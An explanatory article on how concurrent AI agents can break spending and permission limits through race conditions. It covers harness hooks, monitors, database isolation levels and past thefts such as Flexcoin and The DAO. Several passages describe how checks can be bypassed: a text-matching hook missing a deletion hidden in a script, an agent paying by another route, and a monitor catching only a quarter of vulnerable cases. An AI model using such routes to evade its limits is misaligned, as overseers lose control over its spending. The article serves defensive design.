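# Enforcing spending and action limits on concurrent AI agents

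## Agents, limits and simultaneous actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out. It might search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay for something. People who use agents usually set limits on them. For example, a company may cap what its agents spend or withdraw a permission halfway through a job. Such limits are fairly easy to enforce on one agent that does one thing at a time. But when several agents act at once, each can pass its own check even though their combined actions break the limit.

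Suppose a team has a budget of $100, and two agents, A and B, both buy supplies with it. An agent is allowed to buy something only if enough money remains.

| Step | Event | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the balance: $100 left | $0 |
| 2 | Agent B reads the balance: $100 left | $0 |
| 3 | Agent A buys something for $60 | $60 |
| 4 | Agent B buys something for $60 | $120 |

Both agents obeyed the rule and read the balance correctly, yet the team has overspent by $20. If B had read the balance after step 3, it would have found $40 and stopped. Decades before AI agents existed, programmers knew about this kind of fault, in which a program checks a value but acts on it after the value has changed.

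*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, proves the general point using an example with nearly the same numbers, in which two agents can each validly spend 6 from a budget of 10. In that proof, each agent tracks only its own spending, whereas agents A and B check the shared balance. They still overspend because the balance changes between the check and the purchase.

The fault also occurs in practice. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overrunning a budget from public issue reports on 21 agent frameworks, and links 11 of them to a race between agents that share a delegated budget. The count of 11 is rough because two raters agreed only moderately on which mechanism caused each incident, and a collection of failures cannot show how common they are. When Khan reproduced the race in code, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They overspent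 in none with a proper lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the budget and spend.

### Models, harnesses and tool calls

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds its context (the text the model works from), runs its tool calls and handles retries. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds other jobs, including deciding when execution may stop and controlling the budget. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, often in parallel with other subagents.

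The model itself never touches the outside world. It produces a request that names a tool and gives the arguments, the harness or the surrounding application runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context. This exchange is a tool call. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write it as

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

where *d* is the tool, *u* the arguments and *s* the state of the world when the call runs. The call returns feedback *f* and leaves the world in a new state *s*′. The notation makes the $100 fault easy to locate. Both agents checked state *s*, with $100 left. A's purchase moved the world to *s*′, with $40 left. B's purchase then ran in *s*′ on the strength of a check made in *s*, and nothing in the call "buy this for $60" recorded which state the check had relied on.

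### Where simultaneous actions come from

Parallel subagents are the most visible source of simultaneous actions. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, describes a root agent that starts subagents, which can start subagents of their own. By default three are active at a time. OpenAI sets no fixed maximum for that setting, the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents in a run. Every agent in the tree has the same tools, so if the root agent can buy things, all its descendants can too. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the same feature in September for agents that run on a harness hosted by OpenAI. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents run in the background by default and can start others down to a depth of five, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Each normally starts with its own fresh context, so one subagent does not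 automatically learn what another has just bought.

Agents can overspend a shared budget even when their purchases run one at a time. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the application waits until the active agents have finished or paused for a tool call, runs the pending calls one after another, and sends back the results. Suppose two subagents check the balance in the same round and both see $100. In the next round both ask to buy, the application runs the purchases in order, and the team spends $120, because both checks came before either purchase. OpenAI advises developers to prefer a single agent where "Agents would contend over the same mutable resource", and a shared budget is such a resource.

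A single agent can also race against itself. Models often ask for several tool calls in one response, and harnesses differ in what they do next. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found most of the possible answers:

- Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent run everything sequentially.
- Claude Code runs calls together only if the tool's definition marks them as safe to run that way, which covers reading and searching but leaves out edits and shell commands.
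- Gemini CLI forces file edits into sequence, runs other calls in parallel, and gives the model a switch for making any call wait for the previous one.
- Pi runs calls in parallel, with a queue for each file so that two edits to it cannot collide.
- OpenCode runs parallel calls with no cap on their number.

Several of these safeguards protect files, and a queue for each file doesn't prevent two purchases from running at once if they share no file. Claude Code's default is broader. It treats a tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless someone marks it safe, so a purchasing tool would not run alongside other calls in the same response. Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven, checks a session cost cap before each turn and then starts all of that turn's tool calls concurrently, so the cap is checked only once per turn, however many calls the turn contains.

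Retries are the least obvious source of simultaneous actions. Suppose a harness sends a payment request, gets no reply for thirty seconds and sends the request again. The first request may have failed, it may have succeeded with only the reply lost, or it may still be running. In the last case, one agent is now making the same purchase twice at once. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, list two things, among others, that make authority over agents hard to control: retries of operations with unknown outcomes, and subagents that continue after the parent has changed its plan. Khan notes that a single loop of retries costing a few cents each can run to thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

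### What it takes for a limit to hold

"Total spending never exceeds $100" is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches. As the $100 example shows, an invariant can be broken even when every agent follows its rule. The cause in that example is a race condition, which means that the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations happen to run. Race conditions are hard to catch in testing. If A is usually a second faster than B, the team could run its two agents a hundred times and see nothing wrong.

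The remedy, in principle, is to make the check and the purchase atomic. An atomic operation takes effect as one indivisible step, with nothing else able to happen in the middle. Suppose that whoever keeps the balance offers one such operation: subtract $60 if at least $60 remains, and otherwise refuse. A and B can now call it in any order, even at the same moment, and exactly one of them gets the money. (Databases extend the idea to groups of reads and writes, called transactions, with several grades of protection.)

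An atomic check is of little use if an agent can get around it. If B also has the number of a company credit card, it can pay without triggering the subtraction. Security engineers therefore ask for complete mediation, meaning that every path to a protected action must pass through the check. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is difficult with agents because one action by an agent may set off effects in other tools, in agents it has delegated to and in outside services. Somebody has to find and cover each of these paths.

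The sink, the component that makes an action take lasting effect, is the natural place to look for a point that all the paths share. For a purchase, the sink is the payment service that moves the money, and for a code change, it is the repository that accepts the change.

### Rules in the prompt, in the harness and at the sink

A team can state its $100 limit in the model's instructions, program it into the harness, or have the payment service apply it. A product description might call any of these a "spending limit", but they differ greatly in how sure the team can be that the limit will hold.

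A rule in the prompt works only as far as the model follows it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of a rule that required a certain comment under the first line of every function the agent added or changed. They added the rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. Depending on the wording, Claude Code complied in 64% to 78% of sessions with claude-opus-5 and in 17% to 72% with the less capable claude-sonnet-5. Two open-weight models on another harness stayed below 21% with every wording. A session failed if a single function lacked the comment, and a model may well take a spending rule more seriously than this trivial one. Still, it is discouraging that wording alone changed compliance so much. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) covers a wider range of rules, with 2,053 instructions from real projects, and judges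 compliance from what the agents committed. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where the instruction applied, and 37.3% in no such commit.

Better models may well close that gap. They would not fix the $100 budget, because A and B followed their rule perfectly.

A check in the harness is ordinary code, so it does not depend on the model's cooperation. In *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), the model only proposes actions, and the host program authorizes and executes them. Claude Code lets users attach a script, called a hook, that runs before a tool call and can block it. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that blocks any shell command containing database keywords such as DELETE or UPDATE.

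The hook in that example searches the text of the command, so it misses a deletion that the agent saves in a script and runs by the script's name. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a code commit hidden inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. It moves the check into the operating system's kernel, where the check can catch what a script does as well as what the tool call contained. This covers far more of the ways an agent can act on one machine, but it does not cover a colleague's agent on another machine that draws on the same $100.

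A harness check can also be out of date by the time the call begins, because the hook finishes first and its result doesn't reflect later changes. If A and B run under separate harnesses, both hooks can approve $60 within the same second, each correctly according to the balance it read.

The payment service is better placed to enforce a spending limit. If it holds the balance and every payment passes through it, then purchases by A and B, purchases from inside a script, and retries all reach the same point, and the service can check the balance and deduct the payment in one step. However, it receives only an amount and a payee, so it usually has no way to check whether the user wanted the purchase.

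### Five kinds of limit

How much that lack of context matters depends on the limit. The limits people set on agents fall into five kinds, which differ in what a check has to establish.

1. *A cap on a total.* The team may spend $100. The check depends on the sum of what all the agents have spent, including purchases still under way.
2. *A limit on how often an action happens.* An agent may send ten emails an hour, or issue one refund per order. The check depends on a count of past actions, and an accidental repeat can break the limit by itself.
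3. *A permission that must still hold.* A manager approves a report for a client and withdraws the approval while the message is waiting in a queue. The agent's check was correct when it made it. What counts is whether the approval still stands when the message goes out.
4. *A condition across several objects.* An account must keep at least one administrator. It has two, Ana and Ben. One agent removes Ana after confirming that Ben is there, while another removes Ben after confirming that Ana is there. The agents changed different records, so neither got in the other's way, and the account has no administrator left.
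5. *A judgement about meaning.* The agent should buy only what the user would want. No counter or record contains the answer, so a person or a model has to form a view, and that takes time.

Rules that require judgements about meaning may be a fairly small share of the total. Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects by what it would take to enforce them. Of these, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Another 38% required looking at the contents of files, 29% could be decided from a single event such as one command, and 16% required a memory of earlier events, as in "run the tests before committing". The proportions could be quite different for agents that shop or answer customers. But 81% of the projects had at least one rule that required memory, and enforcing a cap on a total also requires it.

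The central question is for which of these five kinds a system can check and act in one step. For the $100 budget, the answer largely depends on who holds the balance. A payment service that holds it can check and deduct in one step, but a team that keeps its own ledger and buys from an outside shop must keep two separate systems in agreement. For a user's wishes, it is not obvious that any single component could both check and act.

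## The gap between checking and acting

In the $100 example, agent B read the balance correctly but acted on it after it had changed. Programmers call this fault TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". A program checks a fact, such as "at least $60 remains", and later takes an action that is safe only if that fact is still true. Between the check and the action, something makes the fact false.

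Two other faults can look the same on a bank statement. If the ledger was missing last week's purchases, *F* was already false at *t*₁, and B would have overspent however quickly it acted. If B looked up the marketing team's balance by mistake, that balance may have stayed at $100 all day, but it was the wrong one to check. A team can reproduce either of these faults with a single agent, whereas a TOCTOU fault appears only when something else happens between the check and the action.

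*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit such a fault. The program must leave an interval between the check and the action that depends on it, and someone must be able to change the checked fact during that interval. If only B can spend from the account, and B buys one thing at a time, the interval is harmless.

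### File races on Unix

Bishop and Dilger wrote about Unix, an operating system where some programs run with full administrator privileges no matter who starts them. When such a program saves a file for an ordinary user, it should change only files that the user could change anyway. Since 1979 Unix has had a call named access, which checks whether the user has permission for a given file. The program calls access with the file's name and, if the user has permission, calls open with the same name.

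Unix looks up a file's name again each time a program makes a call that uses it. If a program checks a user's file, and the user replaces that file with a link to the system's password file before the program opens it, the program opens the password file instead. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw, and a mail delivery program had a similar one.

Bishop and Dilger call this a binding flaw because the binding between a name and an object changes. Unix programs can also refer to a file more directly, using a number called a file descriptor that they receive when they open the file. The descriptor stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name. If the check and the action both use the descriptor, pointing the name at a different file has no effect on them.

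To look for such flaws, Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searches source code for pairs of calls using the same file name. They ran it on the mail server Sendmail and got 24 suspicious pairs. They checked these by hand and confirmed five flaws, one of which let a user read other people's confidential files. Sendmail's author fixed that flaw by changing the file's permissions through its descriptor instead of its name. Better tools could find more flaws, but Bishop and Dilger also showed that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it contains one.

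A file descriptor guarantees that the program acts on the same file it checked, but the file's contents can still change. That matters for a budget because A and B both checked the right account, but the amount in it changed.

### Why a smaller gap was not enough

Using a file descriptor could not make the access call safe, because the call accepts only a name. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no sequence of the usual file calls could make it safe against an attacker who can always swap files between calls. The attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each check and a forbidden one just after it, so every check finds the permitted file and every other call finds the forbidden one, however often the program repeats the check. Dean and Hu note that the argument also applies beyond files, to any case where a program cannot check something and acquire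 it in a single atomic operation.

They then tried to make the race too hard to win. In their scheme, the program checks and opens the file once and then repeats both steps *k* more times, confirming each time that it has opened the same file. An attacker has to keep swapping the two files back and forth and must win at least 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning each race is *p*, and the races are independent, the chance of winning them all is about

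*p*^(2*k* + 1)

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 7, that probability is one in 10¹⁵. In tests of the unprotected gap, *p* looked small enough. Out of a million attempts, 14 succeeded on a single-processor FreeBSD machine and 117,573 succeeded on a machine with two processors, where the attacker's program could run at the same time as its target.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke the scheme in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. With *k* = 7, their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. With *k* = 100, its success rate still ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the system.

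Their attack worked because the attacker supplied the file name, and could lengthen the gap by choosing one that took the operating system a long time to look up. While the privileged program waited for the disk, the attacker had time to make the next swap, and could also tell when each call had begun. This pushed *p* close to 1, where requiring the attacker to win several races in a row gives little protection. At *p* = 0.99, an attacker wins 15 races in a row 86% of the time. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) later broke another probabilistic defence and advised programmers to use methods with a proof of security.

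An attacker who cannot lengthen the gap can still keep trying. Dean and Hu's million attempts on FreeBSD took about 13 hours. At that pace, and at 14 successes per million, an attacker would need roughly 50,000 attempts, or about forty minutes, for an even chance of at least one success.

Narrowing the gap between check and purchase does reduce accidental collisions. If two agents aren't trying to exploit the gap and their timing is random, halving it should roughly halve the number of collisions. That may be enough for a team that can tolerate an occasional overrun, but it can't guarantee that spending never exceeds $100.

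Borisov and colleagues recommend a method that needs no separate check. The privileged program starts a helper, which gives up its special privileges, opens the file as the ordinary user and passes the descriptor back. The operating system applies the user's permissions as part of opening the file, so the program doesn't rely on an earlier check that may be out of date. On their Linux machine this took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for Dean and Hu's scheme with *k* = 7 and 393 with *k* = 100.

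### Races for money

On March 2, 2014, a thief stole 896 bitcoins, then worth more than $600,000, from Flexcoin, a company that stored bitcoins for its users. According to the company's statement, which SecurityWeek quoted, the thief sent thousands of simultaneous requests to move coins between accounts. The requests went through before the balances updated, so the sending account was overdrawn. In *The race condition that led to Flexcoin bankruptcy*, Mihalcea attributes the theft to checking the balance and debiting it in separate steps. Flexcoin could not absorb the loss and closed.

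The Flexcoin theft exploited the same flaw as the $100 example, but with a thief making the requests instead of two honest agents. Flexcoin needed to check the balance and debit the account in one atomic operation. Binding the check to the right account would not have helped, since each request could read the right account and still get an old balance.

In June 2016, an attacker stole from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, without needing simultaneous requests. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), a notice from one of Ethereum's creators, explained that the attacker called the fund's "split" function and then called it again from inside the first call. The function updated the balance only after paying out. The payment handed control to the attacker's program, which requested the same money again while the balance was still unchanged, and could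 do so many times in a single transaction. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), written the same day, put the loss at over $40 million, and Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts it at roughly $60 million. The Ethereum community reversed the theft that July by changing the blockchain itself, which few victims of an overspent budget will be able to do.

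A harness that runs purchases one at a time can still overspend if one purchase triggers another before the harness has recorded the first. Programmers call this kind of fault re-entrancy. The harness can prevent it by lowering the balance before paying out.

A bank fraud from the same period looks like another race condition but probably had a different cause. *14 Charged in Million Dollar "Gone in 60 Seconds" Bank Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, 2012) announced charges over the theft of more than $1 million from Citibank. The group made several withdrawals from the same account within 60 seconds, using cash advance kiosks in casinos. The ringleader later pleaded guilty. In one case, according to the office's *Ringleader Pleads Guilty To Million Dollar Bank Fraud*, two of the thieves withdrew ten times what the account had received.

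According to court documents quoted in SC Magazine's *Feds charge 14 with making ATM cashouts appear like one*, Citibank's system treated "identical, near-simultaneous withdrawals as duplicates of a single withdrawal". On that account, a faster or better-timed balance check at each kiosk would have made no difference, because the bank had recorded several real withdrawals as one. Anyone who tries to stop an agent's accidental repeats by ignoring requests that look alike can make the same mistake, because two subagents may each have a good reason to buy the same $60 item in the same minute.

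### One-time codes that worked twice

Check-then-act faults are still common in new software, including systems that grant permissions. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. Once the user agrees, a server issues an authorization code, which the application exchanges for tokens that grant access. The standard requires that each code work only once.

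In Better Auth, a login library, the server looked up a code and then deleted it in a separate step. GitLab's July 2026 security advisory, *CVE-2026-53518*, explains that two simultaneous requests could both find the code before either deleted it, and each would then receive its own set of tokens. GitLab classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw and rates its severity as high (8.1).

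Other projects disclosed the same fault this year. Apache CXF's *CVE-2026-57818* describes it in a widely used Java framework, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CGR7Y3J8 · supabase/auth* describes a case that the model Claude Mythos Preview found by analysing the source code. Both reports rate the severity as low. In the supabase case, an attacker must already hold a valid code and the application's credentials.

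The delete command in the supabase code also reported success when there was nothing left to delete, so nothing showed that another request had already deleted the record. Anthropic suggested either locking the record before checking it or confirming that the delete had removed exactly one record before issuing any tokens. NocoDB, a database tool with the same flaw, now uses a single command that marks the one-time code as used only if it is still unused, according to the advisory in Corgea's *NocoDB*. Only one request can then get tokens, however many arrive together.

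These faults can occur without an attacker. Corgea's *Better Auth* covers a related flaw in refresh tokens, which an application uses to renew its access. Two browser tabs that share a token can trigger it, as can a mobile app that retries after a brief failure. An agent's harness that retries a token request could plausibly trigger it too.

### How a model's thinking time widens the gap

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only two papers devoted to this fault in AI agents. One examined ten open-source agents that operate a web browser and found that a page can change after an agent plans an action but before it acts.

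The earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), covers agents more generally. Lilienthal and Hong began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents work with simulated bank accounts, calendars, messages and travel bookings. They removed the tasks meant for testing a different kind of attack and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. Each task came with a reference sequence of tool calls that completes it. They reviewed these sequences by hand and marked a task as vulnerable if an early call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed. For example, an agent that finds a free hour in a calendar and then books it relies on the hour still being free.

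Of the 66 tasks, 56 were labeled vulnerable. The label required only that a change could break the agent's plan, so the count measures how often a TOCTOU fault is possible, not how often one occurs. The share would be lower among all agent tasks, because a task with one tool call has no gap between calls.

Lilienthal and Hong then tested three countermeasures on an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

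| Countermeasure | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check early and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 out of 66 |
| State monitoring | A monitor watches for pairs of tool calls that a model has labelled as risky, and halts the second call | Caught 25% of vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own |
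| Tool fusing | One combined tool replaces a risky pair of calls | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Rewriting the prompt barely helped. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools, and that rewriting would help more with looser requests. The monitor missed at least three quarters of the vulnerable cases. It relied on labels that GPT-4o had assigned from the tools' descriptions, without the user's request. Reading an inbox and then sending a message may be risky in one task and harmless in another, though the tools' descriptions are the same in both.

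With all three measures combined, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This seems inconsistent with the hand count, in which 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. The 12% may cover only the runs that the monitor flagged. The monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable cases in the agent's own sequences, which would be about 8 of the 55, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, the true share was much higher both with and without the measures.

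The timing result is more informative, because it shows that the model's own work accounted for nearly the whole gap between the two tool calls. After the first call, the model has to process the result, select the next action and write out the second call. Fusing the two calls skips these steps, and it shortened the gap by 1.63 of its 1.70 seconds.

The 1.70-second gap is far longer than those in the Unix races. It is more than 500,000 times the roughly 3 microseconds that the access and open calls took together on the Linux machine Borisov and colleagues used. A model that reasons at length before each call would leave an even longer gap. An attacker might also be able to lengthen it by giving the agent a long document to read, much as Borisov and colleagues did with slow file names, though Lilienthal and Hong did not test this.

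The fused tool is described as atomic, but it still makes two calls, 0.07 seconds apart on average. Another agent could buy something between them. Only an atomic check and deduction at the payment service would close the gap completely.

Fusing the check and the action also means the model doesn't see the result of the check before the action runs, so it can't decide whether to go ahead. This works for conditions that ordinary code can evaluate, such as "buy this if at least $60 remains". It doesn't work for "buy this if the reviews look genuine", because the model has to read the reviews first, and the price or stock may change while it does.

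## Isolation levels and the errors they allow

A payment service usually keeps its balances in a database, and databases have had to handle simultaneous checks and changes since the 1970s. They offer several grades of protection, called isolation levels, some of which let agents A and B exceed their $100 budget. Which levels prevent overspending depends on how the team has laid out its records.

To begin with, suppose the database holds the money itself, so that recording a purchase is the same as making it.

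### Transactions and serial order

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. The program starts a transaction, performs the reads and writes, and then issues a commit. If the commit succeeds, all the writes become permanent together. If it fails, the transaction aborts and the database rolls it back, undoing all its writes.

The strongest isolation level guarantees serializability, which means that concurrent transactions have the same result as if they had run one after another in some order. Suppose agents A and B each run a transaction that adds up what the team has spent and records a $60 purchase only if the total stays within $100. In either order, the second transaction would count the first $60 and record nothing. Since neither order ends with $120 spent, a serializable database can't produce that result. This protects the limit only if each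 transaction would respect it when run alone.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines serializability using a graph built from a history, which lists the reads and writes of all the transactions in the order they happened. Two actions in different transactions conflict if they touch the same item and at least one is a write. For each conflict between committed transactions, the graph has an arrow from the transaction that acted earlier to the one that acted later. An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any equivalent one-at-a-time order. The history is serializable if such an order exists, which is true exactly when the arrows form no loop, since a loop would require A to come both before and after B.

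Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, argued that the existing definitions of the weaker levels were either imprecise or ruled out efficient designs. Adya's approach defines each level by the kinds of loop it forbids. *Generalized Isolation Level Definitions* (2000) distinguishes three reasons for an arrow from A to B:

- B reads a value that A wrote.
- B overwrites a value that A wrote.
- B overwrites a value that A read. This is an anti-dependency.

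Anti-dependencies matter most for budgets. An anti-dependency occurs when transaction A reads the balance and transaction B then changes it, so A's check is out of date. This is the database version of the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault.

### Four isolation levels

Serializability costs time, because transactions have to wait for one another or start again. Databases therefore also offer weaker levels. Four matter here:

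- *Read committed.* A transaction reads only data that other transactions have committed. Another transaction can change that data a moment later.
- *Repeatable read.* Once a transaction has read a row, nobody else can change that row until the transaction ends. New rows can still appear.
- *Snapshot isolation.* A transaction reads the committed data as it stood when the transaction began. Its commit fails if another transaction has meanwhile committed a change to a record that it also wrote.
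- *Serializable.* The result matches some one-at-a-time order.

One way databases enforce these levels is two-phase locking. A transaction locks each item before reading or writing it, and takes no new locks after releasing one. Several transactions can share a read lock, but a write lock excludes all others. If two transactions each wait for a lock the other holds, the database aborts one of them.

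Optimistic validation lets transactions run without waiting. When a transaction tries to commit, the database checks whether another transaction has changed any data the first one read. If so, the first transaction aborts and the program has to start it again.

Serializable snapshot isolation adds a check to snapshot isolation. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) explains that the check looks for two anti-dependencies in a row because searching for complete loops would be slower. Every loop that snapshot isolation allows contains such a pair. Some pairs are not part of a loop, so the database occasionally aborts a harmless transaction.

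### One counter

The simplest way to store the budget is a single number, *s*, for the total spent. In database shorthand, r is a read, w is a write and c is a commit, so the overspend looks like this:

`rA(s=0)  rB(s=0)  wA(s=60)  cA  wB(s=60)  cB`

Agents A and B both read 0, add 60 and store 60. Each read the counter before the other wrote it, so each must come before the other, which makes a loop. B's write erases A's, an error called a lost update. The counter now shows $60 although the team has spent $120, so the next agent to check it will find $40 still available.

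Read committed allows this, because both agents read only committed data. Snapshot isolation prevents it. When B tries to commit, the database finds that A has changed the same record since B began, and aborts B's transaction. B starts again, reads 60 and stops. Repeatable read also prevents it when the database uses locks, because A and B both hold a read lock on the counter and neither can write until the other finishes. The database aborts one of the transactions to end the deadlock.

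Lost updates have also occurred in agent software. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, worked from an open bug report to reproduce one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The application raised no error when the update was lost.

### One row per agent

A team that wants to see who spent what might give each agent its own row, with *a* for A's spending and *b* for B's. The rule is now that *a* + *b* must not exceed 100.

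`rA(a=0)  rA(b=0)  rB(a=0)  rB(b=0)  wA(a=60)  wB(b=60)  cA  cB`

The arrows again form a loop, because each agent read the other's row before the other changed it. But the agents wrote different rows, so snapshot isolation detects no conflict and lets both commit. Berenson and colleagues call this write skew. Their example is a bank that lets one of a customer's accounts go negative as long as the combined balance does not. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) uses the same eight steps to show that snapshot isolation does not guarantee serializability. The earlier case of Ana and Ben, the account's last two administrators, is also write skew.

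Repeatable read does prevent this overspend if the database uses locks. Each transaction keeps its read locks on both rows until it ends, so neither can write while the other is still running.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses the term write skew for a slightly different case. Two agents share a budget, but neither sees what the other has spent, as in the proof in *Global Coherence*. They could overspend even if they ran one after the other, so no isolation level can prevent this. In Sterling's design, agents only propose purchases, and a single component that sees the whole budget runs a fixed checklist on each proposal before accepting it.

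### A log of purchases

Many accounting systems keep no running total. They add a row for every purchase and sum the rows when somebody needs the total.

`rA(sum=0)  rB(sum=0)  wA(new row: 60)  wB(new row: 60)  cA  cB`

Here, A's check depended on a row that did not exist yet, which programmers call a phantom. Repeatable read allows the overspend because it locks only existing rows. Snapshot isolation allows it too, because the agents added different rows. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a list of tasks that must not exceed eight hours in total. Two transactions each find seven hours on the list and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine.

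Only the serializable level prevents concurrent transactions from committing results that they could not have produced by running one at a time. A database that enforces this level with locks needs predicate locks, which cover every row that matches a search, including rows not yet added. PostgreSQL uses serializable snapshot isolation instead. The *Transaction Isolation* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual gives an example in which one transaction sums the rows of class 1 and inserts the result as a new row in class 2, while another does the reverse. Under Repeatable Read, both commit, though running them one at a time, in either order, could not have produced both sums. Under Serializable, one commits and the other fails with an error.

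| How the team stores the budget | Read committed | Repeatable read (with locks) | Snapshot isolation | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter | Can overspend | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| One row per agent | Can overspend | Safe | Can overspend | Safe |
| A log of purchases | Can overspend | Can overspend | Can overspend | Safe |

The table covers programs that read first and then write in a separate command. For the second layout, it covers only cases where every agent already has a row, because a new subagent that adds its own row creates the same problem as a new purchase in a log.

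The names databases give their isolation levels are unreliable. In PostgreSQL, Repeatable Read is snapshot isolation, and before version 9.1, so was Serializable. The manual lists phantom reads as impossible under Repeatable Read, which is true in the sense that repeating a search within a transaction never returns new rows. Concurrent agents that check a purchase log at this level can still overspend, though a team reading the manual could easily conclude that the log is safe.

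In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) triggered lost updates in MySQL, another common database, under its Repeatable Read level, which should prevent them. They also found that the strongest isolation level in Oracle's database was snapshot isolation.

### One conditional update

For a single counter, a team can avoid most of this by putting the check and the change into one command:

`UPDATE budget SET spent = spent + 60 WHERE id = 1 AND spent + 60 <= 100`

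This is safe in PostgreSQL even at read committed, which is the default level. Suppose A and B send the command at the same moment:

1. A's command finds $0 spent, locks the row and changes the total to $60.
2. B's command also finds $0 spent, the last committed value, but has to wait for A's transaction to finish.
3. A commits.
4. PostgreSQL checks B's condition again on the new version of the row. Since 60 + 60 is more than 100, B's command changes nothing.

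Step 4 makes the command safe. The PostgreSQL documentation describes this step: "The search condition of the command (the WHERE clause) is re-evaluated". If A's transaction rolls back instead, B's command proceeds with the original $0.

The harness still has to check how many rows the command changed. A refused purchase changes no rows but raises no error, so a harness that ignores the count will treat B's purchase as a success. The addition must also happen inside the command. If the program reads the total, works out 60 itself and sends "set spent to 60", the lost update can happen again.

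Raising the isolation level doesn't improve this command. Suppose A and B each want to spend $30 and there is enough money for both. At Read Committed, B waits briefly and both purchases go through. At PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read, B's command fails because A has changed the row, and B has to start again.

A conditional update can occasionally refuse a purchase that the budget could have covered. If the counter is at $100 and a refund is in progress, the update skips the row without waiting for the refund to commit. For a spending cap, this error is safer than allowing an overspend.

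The method does not work across several rows. PostgreSQL's second check uses the new version of the row the command is changing, but does not include simultaneous changes to other rows. With one row per agent, A and B change different rows, so neither waits for the other. A log has no existing row to change.

A team that needs a log can also keep a counter, and use one transaction to update the counter conditionally and add the purchase to the log. Alternatively, it can lock a shared budget row, sum the log and then add the purchase. This works at Read Committed if every purchase takes the lock, because PostgreSQL takes a fresh snapshot for each command. Once B gets the lock, its sum includes A's purchase. At Repeatable Read, which is nominally stronger, B can overspend. Its snapshot dates from the start of its first command, before the wait for the lock, so its sum misses A's purchase. PostgreSQL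 raises no error, because A only locked the budget row and did not change it.

### What an audit of online shops found

To find out how often real software gets this wrong, Warszawski and Bailis tested 12 programs for running online shops. The programs were written in four languages and used by about two million websites, more than half of all online stores at the time. They installed each program and shopped in it normally, adding items to a cart and checking out, while the database logged every command.

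Their analysis tool searched these logs for dependency loops that could arise if requests overlapped. It flagged a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per program. Restricting the search to the data that mattered, such as stock levels and voucher use, left a median of 37. Warszawski and Bailis then attacked their own installations by sending requests in quick succession. For eight of the successful attacks, they added a 200-millisecond delay between the shop program and its database, so those flaws may be harder to exploit on a real site.

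They confirmed 22 flaws in 11 of the 12 programs. Nine corrupted the stock count and eight let customers overspend vouchers. In three programs, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by submitting several checkouts at the same time. The other five involved the shopping cart. A customer could add a laptop to the cart during checkout and pay only for the pen that was already there.

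Only five of the 22 came from an isolation level that was too weak. In those cases the program had put the check and the write in one transaction, but the database's default level let transactions interfere with each other. Four were lost updates and one involved a phantom row. Serializable isolation would have prevented all five.

In the other 17, the program did not put the check and the write in the same transaction, either because its transactions covered too little or because it used none. The database therefore could not protect the gap between the two steps at any isolation level. Magento, for example, locked a product's stock record before changing it, but had read the stock level for its check before the transaction began.

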